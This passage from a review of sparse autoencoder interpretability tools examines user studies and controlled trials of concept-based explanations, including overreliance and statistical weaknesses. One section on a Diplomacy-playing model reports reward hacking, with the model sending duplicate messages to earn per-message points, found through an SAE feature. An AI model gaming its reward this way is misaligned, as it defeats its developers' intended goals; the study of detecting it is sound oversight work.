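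Over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, adding C2R cut the absorption rate by about two thirds, from 0.191 to 0.066, with no loss in reconstruction. The score for automated descriptions, the most common measure of readability, hardly changed (0.9311 to 0.9309), so a designer who relied on it would have seen no reason to adopt C2R.

An existing design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduced absorption further, to 0.036. It trains smaller sets of features to work on their own within the larger set, which encourages general features to stay general. Jin and colleagues object that it reconstructs the model's activity less well, but the difference in these runs was small (0.960 against 0.962, where 1 is perfect), and reviewers might gladly accept it. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka features also become less sensitive as the autoencoder grows. Jin and colleagues also report that C2R helps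 on two practical tasks, but Chanin recommends dropping both tests, so these results should carry little weight.

Designers can also correct the descriptions without changing the features. Ma and colleagues recommend treating each description as a hypothesis and trying to disprove it with texts that contain the words but not the concept, and texts that contain the concept but not the words. Three quarters of the features they tracked needed no more than two rounds of testing. The new description of feature 1123, as a pattern of adverbs and sequence words, is less informative than "reasoning" would have been, but it doesn't give a reviewer a false reason to trust the answer.

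Ma and colleagues needed about two hours to check each group of up to 20 features, or roughly six minutes per feature. At that rate, checking all 6,144 features of the news classifier's autoencoder would take about 26 days on one machine, so designers would have to start with the features that reviewers see most often.

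## What user studies of sparse autoencoder tools have found

Few studies have looked at people working with SAE features. One, from February 2026, measured whether hypotheses based on features made people more accurate at a task, and its researchers believed it was the first to do so. Most of the others asked people what they thought of a tool for browsing features. There seems to be no trial that randomly assigned reviewers to see or not see SAE explanations before they accepted or rejected an AI's output, whether in medicine, content moderation, fact-checking, programming or image recognition.

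### Telling early training from late

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for gaining territory and made the behaviour that earned rewards more likely. Engineers can't tell from rising rewards what the model is doing to earn them. Reading the games to find out is impractical because one game is about 50,000 tokens long and two training runs produced 6,400 game records.

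Yan and colleagues therefore passed 900 records from the successful run through a second language model, from Google's Gemma family, and tagged the text using an autoencoder with about 262,000 features. They then looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. These features describe the text of the games as Gemma represents it, so they aren't direct evidence about the internal activity of the model that played.

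Single features were often too narrow to be interesting, so a language model discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest by similarity. One group of four features, including ones for empires and royal titles, led to the hypothesis that the model under study increasingly takes on the persona of Napoleon. For comparison, another language model proposed hypotheses from summaries of the games, without using any features.

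Three experts on Diplomacy-playing language models judged 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from, saying whether they could easily apply it to new examples and whether they would want to explore it further. Language models were then given a harder test. From two 250-token passages, one from the first five rounds of training and one from the last five, they had to identify which was which, with and without a hypothesis to guide them.

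| Source of the hypotheses | Experts would explore further | Experts found easy to apply | Significantly helped language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the games | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but those hypotheses helped the language models least. The counts for summaries and single features should be treated with some caution, because none of the examples the paper lists for either source is statistically significant. The result for groups of features is clearer.

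Thirty-two volunteers then did the same task, giving 277 responses covering 18 hypotheses. Yan and colleagues compared their accuracy on the same pairs of passages with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis about dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the Napoleon hypothesis raised it by 35. A hypothesis about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, although it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. The only hypothesis from summaries that helped people, about a growing focus on opposing Germany, raised their accuracy by 41 points.

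The paper says in a caption that most of the feature-based hypotheses improved accuracy, but cautions in its abstract that even features that seem helpful may be "worse than useless" to people. Both statements fit the results, which vary widely, probably in part by chance. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so each accuracy percentage has a margin of error of about 25 points in either direction. The margin is wider for a gain or loss, which is the difference between two such percentages. Chance could explain a loss of 28 points, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 52.

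Several of the pairs contained no foreign language for people to find, which may explain the loss. Volunteers looking for foreign phrases may also have ignored other clues that they would have used without the hypothesis. A doctor could similarly lose time on a feature that is active when its concept is absent.

The hypotheses may look more useful in this test than they would be in practice, because the researchers picked one passage in each pair from text that activated the feature, so that people would see relevant examples. Suppose the Napoleon persona appears in 30 per cent of late passages and 10 per cent of early ones. If every late passage in the test contains it, someone who knows the hypothesis, and guesses when both passages or neither contain the persona, will be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if the passages are chosen at random. However, when the researchers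 tried both methods with language models, single features helped by about the same amount (8 points with selected passages and 7 with random ones), so the bias may be smaller than this example suggests.

The study is good evidence that some feature-based hypotheses can help people make a judgement, and that expert approval doesn't show which ones will. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer with a single case. The volunteers had no AI answer to accept or reject, so the study couldn't measure overreliance. It also had no sham condition, such as a plausible hypothesis about an unrelated habit, so some of the gains may have come from reading the passages more carefully.

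### Reviewing a training run

The same project shows how features can help developers review a model they have trained themselves. One of the two training runs succeeded and the other stalled, but they earned similar rewards until the ninth of 25 rounds. A classifier that used 20 features could tell the runs apart fairly well from the sixth round and almost perfectly after the ninth. Most of the signal came from one feature, which was active when the model correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful model learned to use this command.

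Three rounds of warning would be valuable in an expensive training run, but the researchers already knew which run had failed when they looked for the difference, and they had only one failure to study. The feature was useful because it drew attention to a command nobody was counting. An engineer who knows the command matters can count its uses directly, without an autoencoder.

Another feature led the researchers to a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in a way its designers didn't intend. The model received 0.02 points for each message it sent during some phases, and the feature showed that the model had begun sending duplicates. While checking this by hand, the researchers noticed that the model was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. A simple text search confirmed both kinds of duplicates.

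Nobody reviewed the run without features, so it is unclear whether an engineer reading a sample of games would have noticed the duplicates anyway. The project did compare features with the automated summaries, which described broad strategy and largely missed small habits such as issuing ultimatums. This suggests that features can add to a summary, at least for a reader looking for habits rather than strategy.

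Yan and colleagues also gave ten of the feature-based hypotheses to an untrained model as instructions. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as clearly significant (t = 2.91). They describe ten games with the instructions and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games per condition gives a t of about 2.1, which is borderline. A t of 2.91 would correspond to twenty games per condition. The experiment used all ten hypotheses together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

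### Ranking features by a classifier's errors

With the news classifier in SAEfarer, an engineer has the more familiar task of finding out why a model makes certain mistakes. The tool can rank features by their link with one mistake, such as filing Sci/Tech stories under Business, or with a wider group of errors. For a wider group, the engineer sets the predicted or true class to "Any" or "Different". Choosing Business as the prediction and "Different" as the true class ranks features by how often the model wrongly chose Business. Changing the prediction to "Any" ranks them by the model's overall error rate.

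The ranking uses the share of a feature's articles that contain the chosen error, so it can favour rare features. A feature active on four articles, two of them misfiled, scores 50 per cent. It outranks a feature active on 400 articles, 120 of them misfiled, which scores 30 per cent but is connected with 60 times as many mistakes. The table also lists how often each feature activates, and an engineer who notices that figure can take it into account.

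Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five doctoral students who researched how to interpret or explain machine learning and already knew about SAEs. Each student joined a two-hour video call with a tutorial, practice questions, 30 minutes of open exploration of the news classifier, and an interview. The students found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average score of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "Good".

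Participants' complaints bear more directly on whether features can support a judgement. The tool showed only a few words around each activating token, and participants often asked to see the whole article. Some students found features with high error rates where the model's errors looked reasonable. They couldn't tell from the snippet alone whether the model was wrong or the dataset was mislabelled, so an engineer with the same information might try to fix a classifier that was right.

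Short snippets also made the features harder to understand. Words elsewhere in an article can affect an activation, so a user who copies a snippet into the tool's test box may not see the same response. Some students doubted the quality of the features, partly because they couldn't interpret some of them or reproduce their behaviour. One called SAEfarer "a nice tool" but expected the quality of the autoencoders to limit it. Most students wanted to see all the features active on one piece of text.

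A five-person pilot like this can reveal faults in an interface, but it can't show that features helped anyone understand the classifier, because the exploration had no right answers to score and there was no comparison group working without features. Kerrigan and colleagues also note that professionals may explore a model differently from doctoral students, and that they didn't test people who were new to SAEs.

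### Searching for a concept with ConceptViz

SAEfarer users start from an error, while users of *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) start from a concept, such as "plant", and look for features that represent it in Google's Gemma 2 model. The model has 26 layers, each with a separate autoencoder of 16,384 features.

1. **Identification.** The tool compares the user's query with the written descriptions of all the features and suggests better wording if the query is ambiguous. It ranks the layers by how many of their features are among the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest descriptions, then averages the three ranks. A layer that comes first, second and sixth gets an average of 3.

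2. **Interpretation.** A map places features with similar descriptions near each other. When the user opens a feature, the tool plots example texts by how strongly they activate it and how closely they match its description. A text that activates the feature strongly but matches the description poorly is a sign that the description is wrong or incomplete.

3. **Validation.** The user types in new text to see whether the feature responds, then raises or lowers its activation to see how the model's writing changes.

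In one demonstration, an expert examined a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The plot showed that the feature also activated strongly on a text in which "plant" meant a factory, which the description had missed. Raising the feature's activation still made the model write more about plants, and lowering it made the model write about other things. In another demonstration, a feature near the one for superheroes responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to mythological heroes such as Hercules. These checks address the weaknesses of automated descriptions, but the search in the first stage depends on those same descriptions, so it probably won't find a plant feature whose description is wrong.

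Twelve undergraduate and master's students in computer science took part in the user study. All had experience with language-model research and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explaining AI. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to find and check a feature for a concept they chose. They then rated ten statements from 1 to 5 and answered interview questions.

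Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. Of the 120 ratings participants gave, 116 were favourable and four were neutral. Such uniform approval gives designers little help in choosing what to improve, but participants were more specific in interviews. One found that they sometimes had to change a feature's activation several times to get a meaningful result, and another noted that choosing a layer required knowing how layers differ.

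Li and colleagues conclude that ConceptViz streamlines the search for meaningful features and helps researchers understand more accurately what those features mean. The ratings show that students liked the tool, but not that they found better features or found them faster than they would have with an ordinary feature browser. The researchers could have tested this in the task about negative emotions by giving half the students Neuronpedia instead and comparing how well each chosen feature predicted which new texts expressed negative emotions.

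### Feature maps without user tests

Two other tools organize features into maps, and their papers rely on examples rather than tests with users. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the SAE Semantic Explorer. The tool starts with a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things sorted into 53 categories, and retrieves features whose descriptions resemble those concepts. This is meant to spare users the many features that are vague or irrelevant.

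An ordinary map squeezes thousands of dimensions into two, which can separate similar features. The SAE Semantic Explorer therefore adds a network view. It covers the original space with overlapping groups of nearby features, draws each group as a dot, and connects two dots if their groups share a feature. In one example, the network kept together two features about music albums that were closest neighbours in the original space but appeared further apart on the ordinary map.

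A search for "fox" shows why user tests would be worthwhile. In successive layers, it returned features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. The paper presents this as evidence that related meanings stay close together across layers. But a user who wanted to know how the model represents foxes could easily mistake a Fox News feature for one about the animal.

The second tool, Concept Explorer, arranges features in levels, so that a user can start with broad groups and zoom in. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) demonstrates it on 36,864 features from a small model, SmolLM2, with descriptions by GPT-5 mini. Zooming in on a group of punctuation features revealed a rare one for dashes and list markers, which a user might not have thought to search for.

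Some of the published descriptions appear to contain an error that a new user might have questioned. The researchers put double angle brackets around words to show GPT-5 mini which ones activated a feature. Several descriptions present the brackets as part of the original text, including one about interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The paper also lists such brackets among the patterns the tool revealed. A map groups features by their descriptions, so descriptions that repeat the same mistake can appear together and look like a discovery.

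### Features of photographs and X-rays

Studies of image features have also involved people, but haven't tested whether explanations improve their decisions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part in a study of two features from an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one that responded to leafless branches and another that responded to bodies of water. Participants looked at five images that strongly activated each feature, named the concept, and then estimated whether activations were low, medium or high.

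Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on these two features. A reviewer with ready-made descriptions would need less time, but a doctor who wanted to check several features against their example images could still spend far longer on them than on the original diagnosis. The researchers also removed responses from people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. This is a sensible way to exclude careless participants, but it may also exclude people who looked carefully and saw no pattern, which would make the features seem easier to understand.

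*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) describes a system that uses SAE features to write X-ray reports. A radiologist who did not know which model had produced each report kept, edited or deleted each sentence and rated the clinical importance of any errors. This is a fair way to compare reports, but to test the explanations, the study would also have needed radiologists to correct the same reports with and without the features on screen.

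### A controlled comparison using other methods

In the best-controlled study of ordinary people looking inside a language model, *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave people a browser tool that used logit lens and activation patching instead of SAEs. Logit lens applies the model's final output step to its internal state at an intermediate layer, which shows the words that state is closest to. Activation patching copies the state from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but the answer can change to "Paris" if a user drags a state across from a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

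An early workshop showed how hard it is to draw conclusions from displays like the logit lens. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used a notebook version of the tool, and nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a series of male and female pairs ending in "pilot". Several intermediate layers favoured "steward" before the model output "co", presumably for "copilot". The student was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general.

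For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. Among the 61 people analysed, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 knowledge questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more. PatchLens may have taught people less, and it is unlikely to have taught them much more. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in AI, and nobody took a knowledge test beforehand.

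Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Some of this gap comes from the tools' design, because PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example on screen. But many PatchLens users adapted the tutorial's experiments to questions of their own. After a lesson showing that the model has only the information in the prompt, one typed "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". PatchLens users reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users.

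Non-experts gave PatchLens 59.1 out of 100 on a usability questionnaire, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. SAEfarer scored 79 on the same questionnaire. The tools do different things, so the scores don't show which is better designed, but they are a reason not to assume that doctors or editors would find a feature browser as easy to use as researchers do.

Exploring a model may also make people too sure of what they have learned. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material at 3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30 in the other group, but answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent. The study was too small to establish either difference. But PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their scores most on the topics where they did worst, including the difference between a model being confident and being correct. A reviewer who misunderstands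 that difference would be more likely to accept a wrong answer.

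## What controlled trials of concept explanations have found

There is no randomized trial of SAE features, so the closest controlled evidence comes from trials of other explanations that use named concepts. Most of these trials used a concept bottleneck model, which computes its prediction from the named concepts alone. Its explanation is much like a short list of SAE features. The reviewer sees a few concept names beside the prediction and can check them against the input, such as an email or photograph, before deciding. These trials also measured whether people decided correctly, which most studies of SAE tools did not.

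### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, report two online studies with 705 participants and almost 7,000 decisions. Participants in one study classified 10 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and those in the other classified the birds in 10 photographs as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but few know these sparrows. However, anyone can see whether a bird's chest is striped, while people can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

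Each participant worked with no AI, with only the AI's prediction, with the prediction and six concepts, or with the prediction and six concepts they could edit. Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. The AI was right on eight of the ten items everyone saw. Participants received no feedback on their answers during the task.

To edit a concept, a participant clicked its box, and the prediction updated. The model gives each concept a value $c_i$ between −1 (absent) and 1 (present), multiplies it by a weight $w_i$, and adds up the results:

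$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,c_i$$

If $s$ is zero or more, the model predicts "Savannah sparrow", and otherwise "Le Conte's sparrow". Suppose the model gives "striped chest" a value of −0.4 because the stripes are in shadow. That concept has a weight of 2, and the other five concepts add 0.5, so the total is −0.3 and the model predicts "Le Conte's sparrow". A participant who can see the stripes clicks the grey box, which sets the value to 1. This raises the total to 2.5 and changes the prediction to "Savannah sparrow".

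| What participants saw | Emails: correct | Birds: correct | Birds the AI got right: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Prediction and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Prediction and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

In the email study, all three groups with AI support did significantly better than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with fixed concepts as with the prediction alone, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.6, calculated from the reported standard error. This range includes both a slight loss and a gain large enough to matter in practice, so the result doesn't show that the concepts made no difference.

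The concepts made a clearer difference on the emails the AI got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68 per cent of these correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). Judging from the overall figures, both groups were right on about 87 per cent of the emails the AI got right. Fixed concepts therefore seem to have helped people catch errors without making them reject more correct answers, like explanation B in the earlier invented example.

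This is the best evidence so far that named concepts can reduce overreliance, but the AI's errors came from a pool of only six emails, so a few unusual messages could have produced the result. The study also had no sham condition, so the boxes may have helped simply by making people slow down.

The instructions may also account for some of the improvement. Participants in the two concept conditions read a list of the six concepts, with a definition of each and a note of whether it pointed to fraud or to a legitimate email. Participants who saw only the prediction did not get this list. An employer could give reviewers the same short lesson in spotting fraud without any AI.

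Bogani and colleagues also removed the senders' addresses, because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud and none of the six concepts covered it. This made the trial a cleaner test of the concepts, but office workers can usually see the address, so the concepts would probably add less for them than for the trial's participants.

### A different pattern with the birds

With the birds, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no AI, while people who saw only the prediction did not. The direct comparisons between concepts (82 or 83 per cent) and the prediction alone (79 per cent) were not significant, so these results do not show that concepts help more than the prediction alone.

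The concepts also seem to have helped in a different way. On birds the AI got right, people were 85 per cent accurate with the prediction alone and 90 per cent accurate with fixed concepts. Calculated from the overall figures, their accuracy on birds the AI got wrong was 55 per cent with the prediction alone and 50 per cent with fixed concepts, give or take five points for rounding. People without the AI got roughly 70 per cent of those birds right. No difference between fixed concepts and the prediction alone was significant, but the differences lean towards explanation A, which made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

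One explanation is that people who know little about sparrows can't tell whether correctly detected features are enough to identify a Savannah sparrow. They can confirm that the throat is white, which makes the whole answer seem more reliable. People reading emails, by contrast, have their own idea of what fraud looks like and can compare it with the boxes.

Bogani and colleagues instead suggest that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to identify, as with the birds. Yet the only significant advantage of fixed concepts over the prediction alone came from the emails, where the task was familiar and the concepts were vague. The two studies differ in both the difficulty of the task and the clarity of the concepts, so they can't show which one matters. A study of familiar tasks with clear concepts, such as checking invoices for a missing date, would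 help to separate them.

The bird study also excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited (38 per cent) from its analysis, mostly because they failed attention checks. Two thirds of those failures were in the group with no AI. After the first 400 people, the researchers stopped assigning participants at random and filled the depleted groups instead, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone. If the people who failed the checks were also careless in the bird task, removing so many of them from the group with no AI made that group look better than it should, and made the benefit of AI support look smaller.

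### Who edits the concepts

Editing was meant to help people find the model's mistakes, and those who tried it mostly used it for that. In the bird study, participants changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. In the email study, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Participants in the bird study left about two thirds of the model's errors uncorrected, although the concepts were visible in every photograph.

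In the bird study, people classified 88 per cent of photographs correctly when they had edited at least one concept, and 79 per cent when they had not. With the emails, accuracy was about the same with or without edits (82 and 83 per cent). Vague email concepts could explain the difference between the studies. Two of the researchers independently marked which concepts were present, and they agreed on 90 per cent of the marks for the birds but only 74 per cent for the emails. A participant who changes "operational tone" may be replacing the model's label with one that is no more accurate.

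About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird study's results, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly better than that of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more careful in general, and the researchers didn't remove the less careful people from the other groups.

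Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because excluding people who made no edits did not produce a comparable improvement in the email study. Their detailed email results weaken this argument. Compared with people who had no AI, the odds of a correct answer were 1.65 times as high for the whole editing group and 2.04 times as high for those who edited at least once. People who used the controls therefore did better there too, even though the edits themselves seem not to have helped. An employer can offer the controls but can't choose who uses them, so the comparison that includes everyone (83 against 79 per cent, not significant) is the better guide.

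### Better decisions with less trust

Neither study found a significant difference in overall trust in the model between the three AI-supported groups. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who had edited at least one concept agreed less with one of the questionnaire's eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. Their typical rating out of 7 was 3.5 rather than 4 in the email study and 4 rather than 5 in the bird study.

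The statement was true, since the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and participants without it 73 to 76 per cent. Editing seems to have made people more doubtful of a system that was more accurate than they were, perhaps because it drew their attention to the system's errors. In the bird study, the same people made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the prediction, so ratings were again a poor guide to decisions.

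Errors in the concepts may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the birds the AI identified correctly, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.72 among people who saw fixed concepts. The odds did not fall among people who could edit the concepts. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the estimate for the fixed-concept group was too uncertain to establish that its odds fell, partly because no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. If the effect is real, false feature descriptions could increase underreliance. For example, a doctor may dismiss a correct diagnosis if the explanation includes a symptom the patient doesn't have.

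Concepts had less effect on people's confidence in their own answers. In the bird study, people who could edit concepts were more confident than people with no AI, and no other difference was significant. In the email study, confidence was about the same in all four conditions.

### Skin doctors and blackjack players

Two earlier studies also let people edit concepts, and one tested experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each as melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. A model that was right on seven of the ten gave its diagnosis with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The clinicians could change each concept with a slider.

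Five of the twelve clinicians never used the sliders, and two made almost 60 of the 93 edits. Only 14 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who edited concepts were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't. With so few clinicians, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Every clinician saw the concepts, so the study also can't show whether seeing them helped.

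Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66 per cent of the photographs where they edited a concept and 82 per cent of those where they didn't. Furby and colleagues note that 66 per cent is close to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent, and conclude that editing helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. But clinicians who already doubt a diagnosis are more likely to edit a concept, so the doubt may have caused the editing. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show good judgement. If the model diagnosed seven of ten photographs correctly, a clinician who accepted four of those diagnoses and all three wrong ones would agree with it 70 per cent of the time but be right on only four photographs.

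The other study had 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with an AI that suggested moves. Half had an accurate model and half a less accurate one. Within each half, some saw only the suggestion, some also saw concepts (such as the total of their cards), and others could edit the concepts with sliders. Showing concepts without sliders raised the share of best moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with the accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with the less accurate one. Furby and colleagues report this as significant (p = 0.042), but they used a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Each group had only 13 people.

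Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 29 never did. The other 23 agreed with the model more often when they edited, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The rise in agreement is partly due to the measure, which counts a move as agreement if it matches either the model's first suggestion or one it made after an edit. A player who tries several edits therefore has more chances to make a move that counts as agreement.

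People's edits often corrected the concepts, but the model's predictions mostly did not improve and sometimes got worse, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think this is because the model weighs concepts differently from people. For example, a dermatologist may correctly mark a patch of skin as scaly when the model has learned to draw the wrong conclusion from scaliness. A person who corrects the explanation and then trusts the updated answer could make a worse decision than before.

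### Concepts against examples in mushroom picking

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested network dissection, which names a network's units after the parts of images they respond to. This method is closer to SAEs because it labels parts of an existing network instead of building the concepts in. The 501 participants played an online game in which they decided, with an AI's help, whether to pick mushrooms that might be poisonous. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation: a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs, or concepts found by network dissection.

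The similar photographs improved decisions most. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the project, explains why the team separated the three kinds of explanation. In two earlier experiments, with 410 people online and 328 visitors to an arts festival, an app that showed both a heatmap and similar photographs had led to more correct decisions than one without them. Festival visitors told the team they had mostly looked at the photographs. The team designed the concept explanation to improve on heatmaps by connecting the highlighted areas with mushroom concepts.

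The result fits the earlier suggestion that example passages could help SAE users more than descriptions. But the advantage of examples may not carry over to text, because people can compare two mushrooms at a glance but need much longer to compare passages.

Concepts and similar photographs worked especially well when they looked reassuring beside a correct prediction or suspicious beside a wrong one. This is almost the definition of a useful explanation, but designers can apply it before running a trial by measuring how often the explanation looks wrong when the prediction is wrong.

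Suppose an AI answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. If its explanation looks suspicious for 8 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, an answer with a suspicious explanation has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, and the reviewer should look again. If the explanation looks suspicious for 8 of the right answers and only 2 of the wrong ones, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as for any other answer. The explanation then doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to trust the answer, even if it accurately describes what the model did.

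The mushroom trial can't show which situation is more common, because the team hand-picked the photographs to include both reassuring and suspicious explanations. The story about the football club's debts is an example of the unhelpful kind.

### How these results compare with the average

The mushroom trial gave little support to heatmaps, but they have helped some professionals. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports trials with factory workers and radiologists. Both groups were inspecting images, where a heatmap can point to the exact spot that needs a second look. This makes checking quick, as a highlighted route does for a maze, but few concepts in a text can be checked so quickly.

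Taken together, trials show a much smaller effect. The large 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, mentioned above, found no significant benefit from explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with a right and a wrong answer, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People who had an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had only the AI's answer by just 0.09 (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16).

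Even that small benefit comes partly from studies with a high risk of bias, where it was 0.28. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns about bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag's analysis covers explanations that score parts of the input, show examples, or describe what would have changed the answer. It doesn't cover named concepts, but the trials by Bogani and colleagues do.

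In both the email study and the bird study, most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction. The prediction alone raised people's scores by five or six percentage points over working unaided, and adding concepts raised them by another two points in the email study and three or four in the bird study. Haag's effect size of 0.09 is equivalent to a gain of about one point on a ten-item test. This assumes that everyone is equally skilled and gets 80 per cent right, in which case scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

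The overall comparisons in trials of this size can't distinguish a useless explanation from one that prevents two or three mistakes in every hundred decisions. Detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations with 80 per cent power would take about 1,900 people in each group, and Bogani and colleagues had between 85 and 95. With 85 per group, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about 0.43 standard deviations, or five to six points.

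### Whether the results carry over to SAE features

The concepts in the bottleneck trials had several advantages that SAE features usually lack, including being few in number. Bogani and colleagues chose six concepts to keep the task manageable, and participants saw the same six every time. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study about explanations for identifying birds, people liked concepts because birders teach each other in the same terms, but some found them overwhelming. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts in a study of 125 people. Furby and colleagues summarize the result as a preference for 32 concepts or fewer.

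A news article can activate hundreds of SAE features, and the next article will activate different ones. Showing only the top six would keep the list short, but the reader would still have to learn what new descriptions mean for each article. In the email study, by contrast, participants who misunderstood "update notification" had ten chances to work out what it meant.

A fixed list also shows which concepts the model failed to detect. In the sparrow example, the participant catches the error because the box for "striped chest" is grey and she can see the stripes. A list of active SAE features leaves out the inactive ones, and with 6,144 features it has to. A doctor would have to notice that no feature for an enlarged heart had appeared. Even then, she couldn't be sure what its absence meant, because a more specific feature may have absorbed the general one. Designers could give her a fixed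 checklist of features that matter for each diagnosis, but they would be choosing the concepts in advance, much as the designers of a bottleneck model do.

A bottleneck model computes its answer from the concepts on the screen, so a wrong concept may cause a wrong answer, and a reviewer can click the box to see whether it did. SAE features usually have no guaranteed link to the answer, so a reviewer who checks one may learn nothing about whether the answer is right.

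Detectors and reward models that compute their output from SAE features are closer to the models in the bottleneck trials. An engineer could let users switch off a feature and see the score change, as participants did with the sparrows. But when 192 features contribute to one score, switching off one will rarely change the decision, and other features may represent the same concept. Most of the clinicians' edits also had no visible effect, and their experience suggests that users would soon lose interest.

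Concept names are easier to trust in the bottleneck trials than in SAEs, because Bogani and colleagues trained each concept on labelled examples and gave participants its definition, while SAE users usually have only a generated description. But labelled training doesn't guarantee accuracy. On 1,000 test emails, the bottleneck model found only 7 per cent of those that asked the reader to open an attachment and 24 per cent of those that asked for a reply. It still classified 92 per cent of emails correctly, because other concepts compensated. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* reports that concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. It also reports that changing the dataset used to define the concepts produces very different explanations, much as retraining an SAE produces different features.

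These differences mostly count against SAE features as an aid for judging single cases. If six clearly defined concepts that determine the answer improve decisions by only a few points, a changing list of generated descriptions with an uncertain effect on the answer will probably do less. This prediction from similar cases could be wrong for trained professionals, who may learn to use features in ways that online workers don't in a ten-item session.

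It could also be wrong when the six concepts leave out what matters. For example, a fraudulent email might be recognisable by its odd mixture of formal and casual language, which none of the six concepts covers but an SAE feature might. Bottleneck models also need labelled concepts, which most large language models were never trained with, so the practical choice for them is between SAE features and some other explanation added afterwards.

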